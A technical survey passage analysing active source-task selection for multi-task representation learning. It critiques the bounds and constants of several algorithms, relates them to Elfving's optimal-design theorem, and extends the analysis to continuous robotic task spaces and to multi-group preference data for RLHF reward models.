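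With m samples, the squared error in the second feature's direction is about σ²d/m, and this direction makes up a fraction η of the target head. The target's excess risk therefore never falls below about η²σ²d/m. Wang and colleagues set λ and m without reference to ε, so a designer who asks for a lower excess risk will not get it.

The error bound applies only to exact solutions of Wν = w_0, and ν̂ is not one. The proof uses the condition ‖ν̂ − ν‖₁ ≤ ‖ν‖₁ to show that ‖ν̂‖₁ is at most twice ‖ν‖₁, then puts this into the bound as if ν̂ solved the equation. But the condition is very weak, since it holds even for ν̂ = 0, which contains no information about which tasks matter.

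A natural repair is to lower λ as the exploration data grow. The noise in the fitted heads falls like 1/√m, so λ can fall at the same rate if the target sample grows too. A task that the Lasso wrongly sets to zero then adds at most about λ²/m, or 1/m², to the sum. To keep that below ε², m must be of order 1/ε, the same rate as Chen and colleagues' floor. The claimed improvement from 1/ε to a constant therefore has no valid proof, although the absolute-value rule still gives a smaller main term than the squared rule.

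### The assumptions behind both algorithms

Both theorems require W to have full row rank from the start, and the algorithms cannot add a direction that none of the given tasks covers. A known target needs less than full coverage, but the estimate of ν depends on how well the source tasks cover all k directions, including those the target doesn't need.

In the earlier example, the source heads are close to (1, 0), with a second coordinate of ±0.1. The target (1, 0) needs few samples once ν is known, but Wang and colleagues' exploration phase grows with the sixth power of σ_max(W)/σ_min(W), the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. The square of this ratio is 99 here, so its sixth power is about 970,000. The designer would need that many times more exploration samples because of a direction that is irrelevant to the target.

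The designer must also know σ_low in advance, which brings back part of the original circularity, because σ_min(W) depends on the unknown source heads. In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, β is proportional to 1/σ_low⁶, so a cautious guess of half the true value requires 64 times as many samples in the floor, while a guess that is too high loses the guarantee. Both groups acknowledge this limitation but argue that σ_low affects only the lower-order terms, which are unlikely to dominate for reasonable values of d, k and T.

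Both proofs also assume that the inputs have identity covariance in every task, so all pixels have equal variance and no two are correlated. Digit images don't meet this condition, because pixels near the border are almost always black, and blurring or brightening the images changes the variances across tasks.

The estimate of ν relies on the tasks having the same input covariance. When the learned representation misses part of a task's true predictor, least squares fits that part as well as it can with the available features, and the resulting head depends on the correlations between inputs. If all tasks have the same input covariance, the same linear map takes each true head to its fitted head, so apart from noise the fitted heads still satisfy Ŵν = ŵ_0 for the true ν. If the covariances differ, the map differs between tasks, and the estimated relevance partly reflects how similar the tasks'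 inputs are.

### The size of the constants

The digit problem has T = 150, k = 50 and d = 784. Assume the best-conditioned case, in which all the source heads have unit length and three tasks cover each of 50 perpendicular directions. All the singular values of W are then equal, with a square of T/k = 3. Wang and colleagues set the total number of exploration samples to

10⁵·T·k³·(σ_max(W)/σ_min(W))⁶·(d + ln(4T/δ)),

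where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The ratio of singular values is 1, and leaving out the logarithm gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ samples, or nearly 10¹³ per task. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used 100 per task, or 15,000 in all, which is smaller by a factor of about 10¹¹.

Chen and colleagues' constant is smaller but still very large. Their β is 3,000k²R²/σ_low⁶ times (kT + kd), with the kd term also multiplied by a logarithm. Setting the logarithm to 1 gives a β of about 1.3 × 10¹⁰, so the first epoch, which uses 2β samples per task, requires about 3.9 × 10¹² samples in total.

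Sampling is still uniform in that epoch. If the target head is one of the 50 directions, ‖ν‖₂² is 1/3, and the source part of the error bound after the first epoch is about 6 × 10⁻⁷·σ². The target part is σ²k/n_0, which is 0.1σ² with 500 target images. A designer who followed the theorem would therefore start adaptive sampling only after the source error had become negligible.

This also limits Chen and colleagues' claim, repeated in their conference slides, that the algorithm never performs worse than uniform sampling. Again leaving out constants, uniform sampling needs about 2.3 × 10⁸ samples to bring the source part of the bound down to 0.01σ². The adaptive algorithm, with the constants from its theorem, would use nearly 17,000 times as many in its first epoch. The claim holds only for designers who need far greater accuracy than this.

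The target sample is also too small. For the estimate of ν after epoch i, the lemma requires at least 2000/(ε_i·σ_low⁴) target samples. In the best-conditioned case, this is 444 after the first epoch and 889 after the second, so 500 target images are enough only for the first estimate.

Constants in proofs of this kind are usually far larger than necessary. Chen and colleagues expected their analysis to be loose, so they rescaled the constants for their experiments. They report that a minimum of about 50 samples per task in each epoch was enough for the linear model, which is below even the theoretical minimum of about d = 784.

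Their printed schedule does not quite match the totals they report. They replaced 2^−i with 1.5^−i, started at i = 22, and set β to 1/‖ν‖₂². Taken literally, this schedule gives about 56 million samples in the first epoch, but they report only 30,000 to 40,000 after four epochs. If 1.5^−i stands for ε_i² instead, the squared rule gives about 25,000 samples in the fourth epoch, and a floor of 50 per task adds at most 7,500. That matches the reported range, so the printed exponent may be an error.

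### Results on the corrupted digits

Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with uniform sampling on each of the 160 yes-or-no tasks in MNIST-C, giving both methods the same number of source samples. In practice, the algorithm kept earlier samples and drew only as many new ones as each epoch required.

For linear representations, adaptive sampling raised average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and matched or beat uniform sampling on 136 of the 160 targets. For convolutional networks, the gain was 0.68 points, with equal or better results on 133 targets. The convolutional baseline was already more accurate, with most of its error rates below 6%, while most of the linear baseline's were above that.

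The estimated relevance often made intuitive sense. When the target task was to decide whether a glass-blurred digit was a 2, the linear model drew most heavily on tasks that involved identifying 2s with other corruptions. The algorithm wasn't told which digit each task concerned, so it must have found this connection in the data. The convolutional network also favoured those tasks but spread its samples more widely. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may have found less obvious relationships between tasks or that the estimate may have been poor, but their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

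Wang and colleagues repeated the linear experiment with a floor of 100 and compared the absolute-value rule with the squared rule. The absolute-value rule raised average accuracy by 0.54 points, from 92.6%, and did as well or better on 126 of the 160 targets. Both algorithms ran in four stages, so this comparison tests the allocation rule and the estimate of ν, but not the single exploration phase in the theorem. The digit problem also has too few source tasks to meet the condition T > k².

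A model that always answers "no" has an error rate of about 10%. The error rate was 7.4% with the squared rule and about 6.9% with the absolute-value rule. If Chen and colleagues' gain of 1.1 points carries over to Wang and colleagues' run, the error rate with uniform sampling would be about 8.5%. Uniform sampling would then remove about 15% of the always-"no" model's errors, compared with about 31% for the absolute-value rule.

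Wang and colleagues also measured how error falls as the source budget grows, on two targets that they picked at random. For the task "is this sheared digit a 1?", the error rates were:

| Source samples | Uniform | Squared rule | Absolute-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 5.44% | 5.44% | 5.44% |
| 32,850 | 5.38% | 5.11% | 4.96% |
| 44,000 | 5.36% | 5.19% | 4.78% |
| 60,700 | 5.20% | 4.94% | 4.42% |
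| 86,000 | 5.18% | 4.88% | 4.28% |

All three start at the same point because the first 15,000 samples are the uniform exploration data. The absolute-value rule gets below 5% error with about 33,000 samples and the squared rule with about 61,000, while uniform sampling is still not below 5% at 86,000. On the other target, recognising an uncorrupted 9, the two rules each needed the same number of samples as before to exceed 93.7% accuracy, while uniform sampling needed more than 95,000.

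These savings are more impressive than the average gains, but they come from only two targets. The squared rule's error also rises slightly between 32,850 and 44,000 samples, which suggests that random variation of about a tenth of a point is normal. Nearly six times as much uniform data removed only about a twentieth of the errors, although in the theory the source part of the excess risk would fall almost sixfold. Most of the remaining error must therefore have another cause, such as the small target sample or the limits of a linear model, so the error rates are weak evidence about the factors T‖ν‖₂² and ‖ν‖₁² in the bounds.

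The experiment in which selection by relevance beat ten randomly chosen tasks by 2.2 points was smaller, with 200 target images, at least 40 samples per source task and about 12,000 source samples in total. It did use two stages, as in the theorem.

The dataset could favour adaptive sampling because it applies all 16 corruptions to the same MNIST test images. A handwritten 2 in the target's test set can therefore also appear in a source task under a different corruption. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues mention keeping such copies apart. If they didn't keep them apart, an algorithm that concentrates on source tasks about the target's digit would train on more copies of the test images with the correct label.

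### Choosing the penalty in practice

The theoretical value of λ depends on σ_min(W), which Wang and colleagues did not know, so they set λ to 10⁻¹⁰ throughout. With a penalty this small, the Lasso returns almost exactly the smallest-‖ν‖₁ solution for the fitted heads. It therefore hardly shrinks any coefficient, which mostly avoids the problem in the two-task counterexample, but noise in the heads can still push a relevant task's coefficient close to zero.

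Tuning λ can help. On the uncorrupted 9, with 33,000 source samples, the error was 6.3% at λ = 10⁻¹⁰, 5.6% at 10⁻⁴ and 6.9% at 1. Wang and colleagues found no similar optimum on other targets, where smaller values consistently did better. Tuning λ would also require spare target data, which the designer lacks.

The fitted heads varied from one pass over the data to the next even after training had converged, which made the estimate of ν unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the values of ν̂ computed after each of the last 20 passes, both for their own algorithm and for the baselines.

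### When the model is wrong

Adaptive sampling did worse than uniform sampling on 24 of the 160 targets with linear representations and on 27 with convolutional networks. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of these losses are probably due to chance. They examined four of the losses and found that the distribution of samples kept changing from epoch to epoch.

Experiments with the linear model used rescaled digits. When the target was recognising a rescaled 0, the algorithm still drew many samples from other tasks about 0. Its error kept falling, but more slowly than under uniform sampling. When the target was recognising a rescaled 2, nearly all the samples came from tasks about the digit 5.

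With a convolutional network and a rescaled 5 as the target, the algorithm at first concentrated on other tasks about 5 and beat uniform sampling. It then shifted to unrelated tasks, and its error increased. When the target was a sheared 9, the share of samples from other tasks about 9 shrank over time.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that this happens because the linear model fits some source tasks much worse than others. A badly fitted task's head can make it seem useful for the target when it isn't, so the algorithm samples more from it. Because step 2 minimises the total error over all samples, the extra data also pull the representation towards that task. The next estimate of ν uses the distorted representation, so the mistake can reinforce itself. Their conjecture is consistent with the result for the rescaled 2, where the algorithm collected too little useful data and fitted the representation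 to unrelated tasks.

The sampling floor offers little protection if the true relationship is not linear. More samples from every task reduce the noise in ν̂, which is what the floor's guarantee addresses, but they don't correct the error from assuming linearity. A larger floor would help mainly by bringing the allocation closer to uniform.

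## Selecting from a continuous range of tasks, with or without a known target

So far the designer has picked source tasks from a fixed list, but in robotics a task is often a setting that the designer can adjust. A drone that learns to correct for wind faces a different task at every wind speed, so there are infinitely many tasks. *Active Representation Learning for General Task Space with Applications in Robotics* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. Neighbouring wind speeds have almost the same aerodynamics, so an algorithm that treats them as unrelated wastes information. Each change of task can also require a fixed amount of work, such as resetting a large wind tunnel.

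Their model describes each task by a known vector s of T settings and assumes that the head is a linear function of them, w = Ws, where W is a k × T matrix unknown to the designer. A fixed list of T tasks is the special case in which each task has one setting equal to 1 and the others equal to 0, so the columns of W are the source heads, as before. In the general case, T is the number of settings, and the designer can create any number of tasks by combining them.

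### The information matrix

Suppose first that the designer knows all the heads. As before, the aim is to make Σν_t²/n_t small, and the designer may use any ν with Σν_t w_t = w_0. Define the information matrix

M = Σ n_t w_t w_tᵀ,

where the sum runs over the sampled tasks. This k × k matrix shows how much data the designer has in each feature direction. If M is invertible, the smallest value of Σν_t²/n_t is

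w_0ᵀM⁻¹w_0.

To check this, take ν_t = n_t·w_tᵀM⁻¹w_0. This ν is a solution because Σν_t w_t = MM⁻¹w_0 = w_0, and it makes the sum Σν_t²/n_t equal to w_0ᵀM⁻¹w_0. Any other solution equals ν + z for some z with Σz_t w_t = 0. The cross term 2Σν_t z_t/n_t equals 2(Σz_t w_t)ᵀM⁻¹w_0 = 0, so z only adds Σz_t²/n_t to the sum. When all the n_t are equal, the best solution is the shortest one, which is why that vector appeared in the bound for uniform sampling.

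Statisticians know this expression from optimal design, the theory of choosing measurements to estimate chosen quantities as precisely as possible. Sagnol (2009), in *Computing Optimal Designs of multiresponse Experiments reduces to Second-Order Cone Programming*, describes an experimenter who wants to estimate one combination c·θ of unknown numbers θ. Each run of experiment t returns a_t·θ plus noise of unit variance. The experimenter averages the n_t results of each experiment and sums the averages with weights h_t. The estimate is unbiased if Σh_t a_t = c, and its variance is Σh_t²/n_t. This is the designer's problem, with heads in place of the a_t, the target head in place of c and ν in place of h.

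In the linear model, the two problems are the same. Input coordinate j has weight b_j·w_t in task t, where b_j is the j-th row of B. Each source task therefore measures one linear combination of the k unknown numbers in b_j, and the target task's weight is another. If the heads are known and the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the total error of least squares over the d coordinates is about σ²d·w_0ᵀM⁻¹w_0. The bound for unknown heads replaces d with kd + kT.

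### Elfving's theorem

In 1952, Elfving found the best allocation for a single combination, and Sagnol gives the result in geometric form. The construction uses the smallest convex region that contains every head w_t and its negative −w_t. The ray from the origin through w_0 meets the boundary of this region at a point t*w_0, which is a weighted average of some of these heads and negatives. The weights are the best shares of the samples, and the smallest possible sum is 1/(t*²N).

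In the ten-task example, with source heads (1, 0) and (0, 1), the region is a square with corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The line from the origin towards the target head (1, 1) leaves the square at (½, ½), halfway between the two source heads, so each direction should get half the samples. Since t* = ½, the factor is 4, the same as under the absolute-value rule.

This agreement holds in general. If the boundary point is t*w_0 = Σ±q_t w_t with shares q_t, then the coefficients ν_t = ±q_t/t* solve Σν_t w_t = w_0. Their absolute values add up to 1/t*, so a larger t* means a smaller ‖ν‖₁. Elfving's theorem therefore gives the absolute-value rule, applied to the solution with the smallest ‖ν‖₁. It also implies that a task whose head is strictly inside the region, such as (0.1, 0.1) in the example, gets no samples, whatever the target is.

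In an appendix to the published version, Chen, Huang and colleagues also conclude that the absolute-value rule is optimal on a fixed list. They equate w_0ᵀM⁻¹w_0 with Σν_t²/n_t for any solution ν, but the two are equal only for the ν that minimizes the sum. With uniform sampling in the ten-task example, the shortest ν gives a factor of 11.1, while the solution that uses only two tasks gives 20.

The theorem also applies to infinitely many possible measurements, as long as they form a closed and bounded set. *A New Characterization of Elfving's Method for High Dimensional Computation* (2011) notes that even then, the best design never needs more than k of them. For a designer who knows how heads depend on the settings, choosing from a continuous range of tasks is therefore no harder in principle than choosing from a list. *Deriving the Variance-Minimizing Design for Standard Addition via c-Optimality*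 (2026) applies the theorem to standard addition, a technique of chemical analysis.

### What mixing the settings gains

Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that the designer can create any task whose settings vector has length at most 1. These vectors form a unit ball, and the available heads form an ellipsoid.

In the ten-task example, setting the first nine entries to 1/3 and the last to zero gives a vector of length 1. Its head is (3, 0), three times as long as the original heads in that direction. Elfving's square grows into an ellipse that reaches 3 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

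The best task for a known target has settings ν/‖ν‖₂, where ν is the shortest relevance vector. These settings have length 1 and, since Wν = w_0, produce the head w_0/‖ν‖₂, a scaled copy of the target's head. The designer can draw all N samples from this task. Its coefficient is ‖ν‖₂, so the sum is ‖ν‖₂²/N. In the example, ‖ν‖₂² is 10/9, so the factor multiplying 1/N falls from 4 to about 1.1.

This is consistent with the earlier result that minimising ‖ν‖₁ is better than minimising ‖ν‖₂, because that result applies to a fixed list of tasks. There, ν can only divide the samples among existing tasks, and the shares must add up to one, so the objective depends on the sum of the absolute coefficients. When the designer can mix settings, ν describes a new task, and the limit is on the length of its settings vector. The shortest ν therefore gives the right mixture for building that task from the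 original ten.

The gain from mixing depends heavily on the assumption that the settings range over a ball, which allows several to be fairly strong at once. If their absolute values had to add up to at most 1, the available heads in the example would fill exactly the original square, and mixing would gain nothing. With a ball, if all T columns of W equal the target head, a task with every setting at 1/√T has a head √T times as long as an original task's, with the same noise, so it needs only 1/T as many samples. This saving isn't available on equipment that can't turn up many settings together.

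Real settings also tend to have non-linear effects. Suppose the force of the air on a drone has one part proportional to the wind speed v and another proportional to v², so the head is (v, v²), and the maximum speed is 1. If the target needs only the second part, its head is (0, 1), and no single wind speed produces it. If the designer can blow air from both sides, they can take half the samples at v = 1 and half at v = −1. The linear parts then cancel, and the factor is 1. If the wind can blow only one way, the best design, by Elfving's theorem, takes 29% of the samples at full speed and 71% at 41% of full speed, and the factor rises to 34.

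The general framework of Chen, Huang and colleagues allows for such cases by first applying a known non-linear map to the settings, here from v to (v, v²). The available vectors then form a curve instead of a ball, so their theorem does not apply and the designer must search for good tasks numerically.

### When the target is unknown

A designer who doesn't know the target can prepare for the worst one. Among target heads w_0 of length 1, the largest value of w_0ᵀM⁻¹w_0 is 1/λ_min(M), where λ_min(M) is the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix M. Target-agnostic selection therefore tries to maximize that eigenvalue, so that no feature direction is left with little data.

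Chen, Huang and colleagues use one formula for both known and unknown targets. The designer chooses how to divide the samples among source tasks to minimise the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹A. The matrix A is w_0w_0ᵀ for a known target, the identity matrix for an unknown one, and the average of w_0w_0ᵀ over the expected targets if the designer expects a range of them.

The ten-task example shows how the choices compare:

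| Choice of tasks | Tasks used | Factor for target (1, 1) | Factor for the worst target of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the ten tasks | 10 | 11.1 | 10 |
| Absolute-value rule on the list | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Mixed settings, target unknown | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Mixed settings, target known | 1 | 1.1 | no limit |

The third row divides the samples equally between the tasks with heads (3, 0) and (0, 1), as Chen, Huang and colleagues' algorithm does. Equal shares are simple but not optimal. Giving the task with the longer head only a tenth of the samples would lower the worst factor from 2 to 1.1. In general, equal shares can make the worst factor up to k times its optimal value.

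The last row has the lowest factor for (1, 1) because all the data come from a scaled copy of that target. The data contain no information about the perpendicular direction, so a target with head (1, −1) would remain unlearned. A designer who estimates the target badly could likewise choose source tasks that leave the real target unlearned.

### The three stages

In practice the designer knows neither W nor the representation. The algorithm of Chen, Huang and colleagues estimates both, starting with a stage of coarse exploration and then running rounds that each have a target-agnostic and a target-aware stage.

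Coarse exploration draws the same number of samples from each of the T tasks that switch on a single setting. The algorithm fits the representation to these samples and computes an estimate Ŵ of W. It then takes k perpendicular settings vectors v_1, …, v_k from the singular value decomposition of Ŵ, which together reach all k feature directions. In the ten-task example, these are the vector with nine entries of 1/3 and the vector that switches on only the tenth setting. The number of samples in this stage doesn't depend on the accuracy ε, but it does depend on d, k, T and bounds on the singular values of W. The designer must again know these bounds in advance.

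The rounds have tolerances ε_j = 2^−j, as in the 2022 algorithm of Chen, Du and Jamieson. Each round starts with target-agnostic exploration, which draws on the order of ε_j^(−4/3) samples, divided equally among the k tasks v_1, …, v_k. The algorithm uses these samples to improve its estimates of the representation, W and the target head. A designer with no known target skips the rounds and uses the whole remaining budget on these k tasks.

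For a known target, the round continues with target-aware exploration. The algorithm finds the shortest settings vector ν̂ whose estimated head equals the estimated target head. It then draws about ‖ν̂‖₂²/ε_j² samples from the task whose settings are ν̂ scaled to length 1, and refits the representation to the data from both stages. With several targets, it computes the main directions of their average w_0w_0ᵀ, drops those too weak to distinguish from estimation error, and creates one task for each of the rest.

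Target-agnostic exploration does the job that the sampling floor does on a fixed list, but it maintains k tasks instead of T.

The exponent 4/3 comes from a step in the proof that multiplies two bounds. With m exploration samples, the estimated target head is off by about 1/√m, and M⁻¹ is at most of order 1/m in every direction. Their product is of order m^(−3/2), which is below ε² once m exceeds ε^(−4/3). On a fixed list the estimation error entered squared, so a minimum sample count of order 1/ε was enough. The same improvement looks possible here, because w_0ᵀM⁻¹w_0 is at most twice its value for the estimated head plus twice its value for the estimation error. Either way, exploration's share of the budget goes to zero as ε shrinks, because the target-aware stage grows like 1/ε².

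### What the theorem guarantees

For one target, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm reaches an excess risk of ε² with

N ≥ σ²kd·‖ν‖₂²/ε² + lower-order terms.

The lower-order terms come from the exploration samples, which are of order ε^(−4/3), and the coarse stage, whose term doesn't depend on ε. Besides the unit ball and the linear dependence of heads on settings, the theorem assumes standard Gaussian inputs in every task, columns of W with lengths of order one, and a smallest singular value of at least 1.

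For several targets, ‖ν‖₂² gives way to

(k*)² · min{k*, κ²} · max_i‖s_i‖₂².

Here k* is the number of feature directions the targets need, κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of W, and s_i is the shortest settings vector for the i-th main direction of the targets. Chen, Huang and colleagues attribute the middle factor to a weakness of their method. When the targets are spread evenly, any set of perpendicular directions describes them equally well, so a small estimation error can make the algorithm pick directions that are hard to reach.

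Target-aware selection also needs target data for more purposes than uniform sampling does. The usual sample of order k/ε² is enough to fit the final head, but with several targets, the designer also needs samples from targets whose settings are known to learn how the targets relate to the sources. The number of these additional samples grows like ε^(−4/3), and Chen, Huang and colleagues leave open whether target-aware selection can do without them.

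They compare their bounds with the one Du and colleagues proved for uniform sampling over the T single-setting tasks. The table leaves out σ²/ε², constants and logarithms.

| Targets | Coverage by W | Uniform | Target-aware | Target-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Even | k²d | k²d/T | k³d/T |
| One | Uneven | kdT | kd | k²d |
| Spread over all k directions | Even | kd | k³d/T | k³d/T |
| Spread over all k directions | Uneven | dT | k³d | k²d |

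Even coverage means that all the singular values of W equal √(T/k). Uneven coverage means that the smallest singular value is 1, and for a single target the table also assumes that ‖ν‖₂ = 1.

With one target, target-aware selection improves the bound by a factor of T, the number of adjustable settings, whether coverage is even or uneven. With targets spread over all directions, it has a proven advantage only if T is much larger than k² when coverage is even, or k³ when it is uneven, where k is the number of features in the representation. With 50 features, T would have to be far larger than 2,500 or 125,000, respectively, and few physical environments have close to that many settings. Chen, Huang and colleagues say it remains open whether their approach can match uniform sampling when T is at most k³.

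These thresholds are probably higher than necessary. If the heads are known and coverage is even, sampling the k mixed tasks equally lowers the average error over spread-out targets by a factor of T/k, so it helps once T exceeds k. The proof for unknown heads loses another factor of k, which raises the threshold to k².

In the last row, target-agnostic selection has a better bound than target-aware selection because it avoids the unstable choice of main directions. This advantage holds only for evenly spread targets. A designer can't rely on it, because even targets with evenly spread settings can have heads concentrated in a few directions.

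### Fewer tasks, but not always fewer samples

Chen, Huang and colleagues make two statements about target-agnostic selection that seem to conflict. In their introduction, they say it reduces the number of tasks but not the total number of source samples in the bilinear setting, where both the representation and the heads are linear. In an appendix, they claim it also reduces the number of source samples, by a factor of T/k² for spread-out targets with even coverage.

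The statements have different baselines. The introduction refers to an earlier guarantee for alternating minimisation, a method that fits the representation and the heads in turn, while the appendix refers to the bound of Du and colleagues. Using fewer tasks need not reduce the number of samples required, as the information matrix M shows. If every head has length 1, each sample adds 1 to the sum of M's eigenvalues, so after N samples the smallest of the k eigenvalues is at most N/k. When coverage is even, uniform sampling over all T tasks reaches this maximum, and so does uniform sampling over k tasks with perpendicular heads. The designer can therefore use k tasks instead of T but needs just as many samples.

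The appendix's saving requires that the designer can combine settings as the unit ball allows. With even coverage, the k mixed tasks then have heads of length √(T/k), and the saving comes from this stronger signal, since each sample carries T/k times as much information as one from an original task. When coverage is uneven, selection can save samples even with heads of length 1. In the ten-task example, an even split between the two directions lowers the worst factor from 10 to 2 without any mixing.

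Using fewer tasks is worthwhile in itself if each one requires a new wind tunnel configuration, and Chen, Huang and colleagues add that it makes the joint fit easier. But they count only tasks whose number of samples grows as a power of 1/ε. By this count, the target-agnostic version maintains about k tasks, and the target-aware version adds new ones as its estimate of the target changes between rounds. The count excludes the coarse stage, which visits all T settings, so a laboratory would still have to set up each one at least once.

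### Results on synthetic data

Chen, Huang and colleagues first generated data that fit their model, with T = 80 settings and k = 4 features, so T was only slightly above k³ = 64. They deliberately made W cover the feature directions unevenly, which favours selection. For each kind of representation, they compared each method with passive sampling, which chooses source tasks without regard to their relevance. They measured how much of passive sampling's budget each method needed to match its final test loss.

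| Representation | Target-aware | Target-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 38.7% | 51.6% |
| Linear on known non-linear features | 38.7% | 45.2% |
| Neural network | 32.0% | 68.0% |

Target-aware selection reduced the number of source samples by about three fifths or more in each case. Target-agnostic selection reduced it by about half with the two linear representations and by a third with the neural network. Where Chen, Huang and colleagues could measure how well each method recovered the true representation, the target-agnostic version did best, as expected if it spreads its data over all the directions. Recomputing the exploration tasks only after a large change in the estimates barely changed the linear results and slightly worsened the neural network's.

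However, the target data were not scarce, since these results use 8,000 target samples for a linear problem with only 200 inputs. With a noise variance of 1, ordinary least squares on the target data alone would have an excess risk of about 0.026. The training procedure also mixed the target samples with the source samples when fitting the representation, instead of using them only for the final head.

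Chen, Huang and colleagues chose this sample size for the table because it showed more contrast. With 800 target samples, the linear results were similar, but for the neural network, selection had no advantage until the end of the run, when passive sampling stopped improving. They suggest that non-linear representations may need more target data before selection becomes useful.

They were also surprised that passive sampling recovered the representation worst. They suspect that their gradient-descent training works poorly on many tasks at once, and expect passive sampling to do better with the fitting methods from the theory. If so, part of the measured saving comes from training on fewer tasks rather than from better coverage of the feature directions.

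### The pendulum and the drone

The pendulum experiment used a simulator with five continuous settings: two components of the wind, two damping coefficients and gravity. The model had to predict the part of the pendulum's motion that a simple physical formula misses. This part depends non-linearly on the settings, so Chen, Huang and colleagues added squares, cubes and products of the wind components and fitted a linear model with eight features. The theorem's guarantee does not cover this experiment, because the model was only approximately right and had far fewer than k² = 64 settings even with the added terms.

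The algorithm wasn't given the target's settings, so it used 4,000 target samples to infer which source tasks resembled the target. To choose a task, it drew candidate settings at random, kept the candidate whose predicted head was closest to the estimated target head, and searched again more finely around it, with about five repetitions being enough.

Target-aware selection reduced the test loss by up to 20% compared with passive sampling. On the main target, adding source data through passive sampling made predictions worse, an effect called negative transfer. If eight shared features can't describe every task exactly, data from unrelated settings makes the representation fit the target less well. With selection, the loss fell steadily, and the resulting model also controlled the pendulum with less error. On four other targets, selection did not always have a clear advantage, but it was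 usually more stable and ended with a lower loss.

Chen, Huang and colleagues estimated the target's relevance only from the target-agnostic samples of earlier rounds, to avoid the feedback that Chen, Du and Jamieson had suspected on some of the corrupted digits. Keeping the exploration data separate could plausibly prevent this feedback, but the experiment did not compare runs with and without this separation.

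The drone experiment used recorded flights of two drones in various winds. Six flight conditions and three force directions gave 18 tasks, with 11 inputs, two shared features and 500 target samples. The target was the force on drone A in the z direction at a wind setting of 30. Chen, Huang and colleagues could not create new wind conditions for recorded flights, so they used a method similar to the 2022 algorithm for fixed lists. The experiment therefore tests selection on real data, but not the mixing of settings that gives the theorem its advantage.

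With both a linear representation and a neural network, selection lowered the test loss faster than uniform sampling did, although the paper does not report how many samples it saved. The algorithm also ranked the other tasks from drone A among the most relevant, without data on which drone each task came from.

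## Selecting tasks for preference learning and reinforcement learning

So far, each source sample has been a number with Gaussian noise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, uses comparisons instead. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Comparisons are expensive to collect and groups of people have different preferences, so a developer may have few comparisons from the target group and many from other groups.

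Chen and Wang (2024), in *The Power of Active Multi-Task Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat each group as a source task. They describe every response to a prompt by d known features and assume each group's reward is linear in them. If x is the difference between the features of two responses, group t's rewards for them differ by (Bᵀx)·w_t, with B and w_t as before. The target group's reward is a combination of the source groups' rewards, with coefficients ν_t.

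The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks the first response with probability

1/(1 + e^(−g)),

where g is its reward minus the other response's reward. The probability is 50% for equal rewards, 73% for a gap of 1 and 99.3% for a gap of 5.

Coefficients can be negative, so a group whose preferences are the exact reverse of the target's is as useful as one that agrees completely. The algorithm can learn the opposing group's reward and flip its sign.

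### Half by relevance, half uniform

If ν is known, Chen and Wang's algorithm draws

n_t = N·(|ν_t|/(2‖ν‖₁) + 1/(2T))

comparisons from group t, so half the budget follows the absolute-value rule and half is uniform. Every group gets at least half of what the absolute-value rule alone would give it, and Σν_t²/n_t is therefore at most twice its optimal value. The algorithm fits all the source rewards jointly by maximum likelihood, under the constraint that they lie in a common k-dimensional subspace. Adding them up with the weights ν_t gives the target's reward without any target data.

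If ν is unknown, an exploration phase collects comparisons from every group, including the target, and estimates ν with the Lasso. The algorithm then draws a new source sample by the same half-and-half rule and refits the source rewards. Finally, it fits the target's reward to the target comparisons, searching only the subspace spanned by the fitted source rewards.

As in the 2023 analysis by Wang, Chen and colleagues, the exploration sample doesn't grow as ε shrinks. The uniform half avoids the flaw in that analysis because it gives N/(2T) samples even to a task that the Lasso wrongly sets to zero. The proof shows that some exact solution differs from the Lasso's estimate by a vector of length at most about ‖ν‖₁/√T. With at least N/(2T) samples per task, that difference adds only about ‖ν‖₁²/N to the sum, the same order as the main term. A constant amount of exploration is therefore enough,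 and the uniform half at most doubles the later sample.

Exploration can still be large. If it is uniform, its size grows with T‖ν‖₂²/‖ν‖₁², the same factor that selection saves later. A designer with a good prior guess of ν can make exploration much smaller by allocating it in proportion to that guess.

The last step chooses a policy, a rule for picking a response to each prompt. A policy that maximises the estimated reward tends to favour responses whose reward is overestimated. Chen and Wang therefore build a confidence set of reward functions that fit the data and choose the policy with the highest worst-case average reward over that set. This amounts to subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward, which is large if the policy's responses have features that rarely differed between the compared responses.

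### The bound and an example

Up to constants and logarithms, the average target reward comes within ε of the best possible once

N ≥ C*·k(d + T)·‖ν‖₁²/ε² and n_0 ≥ C*·k/ε².

With uniform sampling, T‖ν‖₂² replaces ‖ν‖₁². The coverage coefficient C* equals vᵀH⁻¹v, where v is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses and H is, apart from a small regularisation term, the information matrix per comparison. Suppose the best responses cite their sources, but in each comparison either both responses cite sources or neither does. The data then contain almost no information about the value of citations, and C* is very large. The data need to cover only the best policy's features, because the policy chosen pessimistically is worse than the best policy by at most about twice the best policy's penalty.

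Suppose there are 100 groups, and ν is 0.6 for one, 0.3 for another and 0.1 spread evenly over the other 98. Then ‖ν‖₁² = 1 and T‖ν‖₂² = 45. The half-and-half rule gives the two main groups 30.5% and 15.5% of the comparisons, and its factor is 1.8, compared with 45 for uniform sampling. If uniform sampling needed a million comparisons, the half-and-half rule would need about 40,000, or 25 times fewer. If all 100 coefficients were equal, the two methods would sample the groups in the same proportions.

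The constants in the bound depend on how far apart the rewards can be. A comparison in which people pick the first response with probability p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p). When the rewards differ by 5, a comparison provides about 1/38 as much information as one between two equally good responses, because almost everyone makes the same choice whether the gap is 5 or 6. In the worst case, the bound grows by a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)) at the largest gap, which is about 150 for a gap of 5 and 22,000 for a gap of 10. Chen and Wang initially restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, which keeps this factor to about 5. However, this restriction implies that people pick the better response at most 73% of the time, which is unrealistic for clear-cut comparisons.

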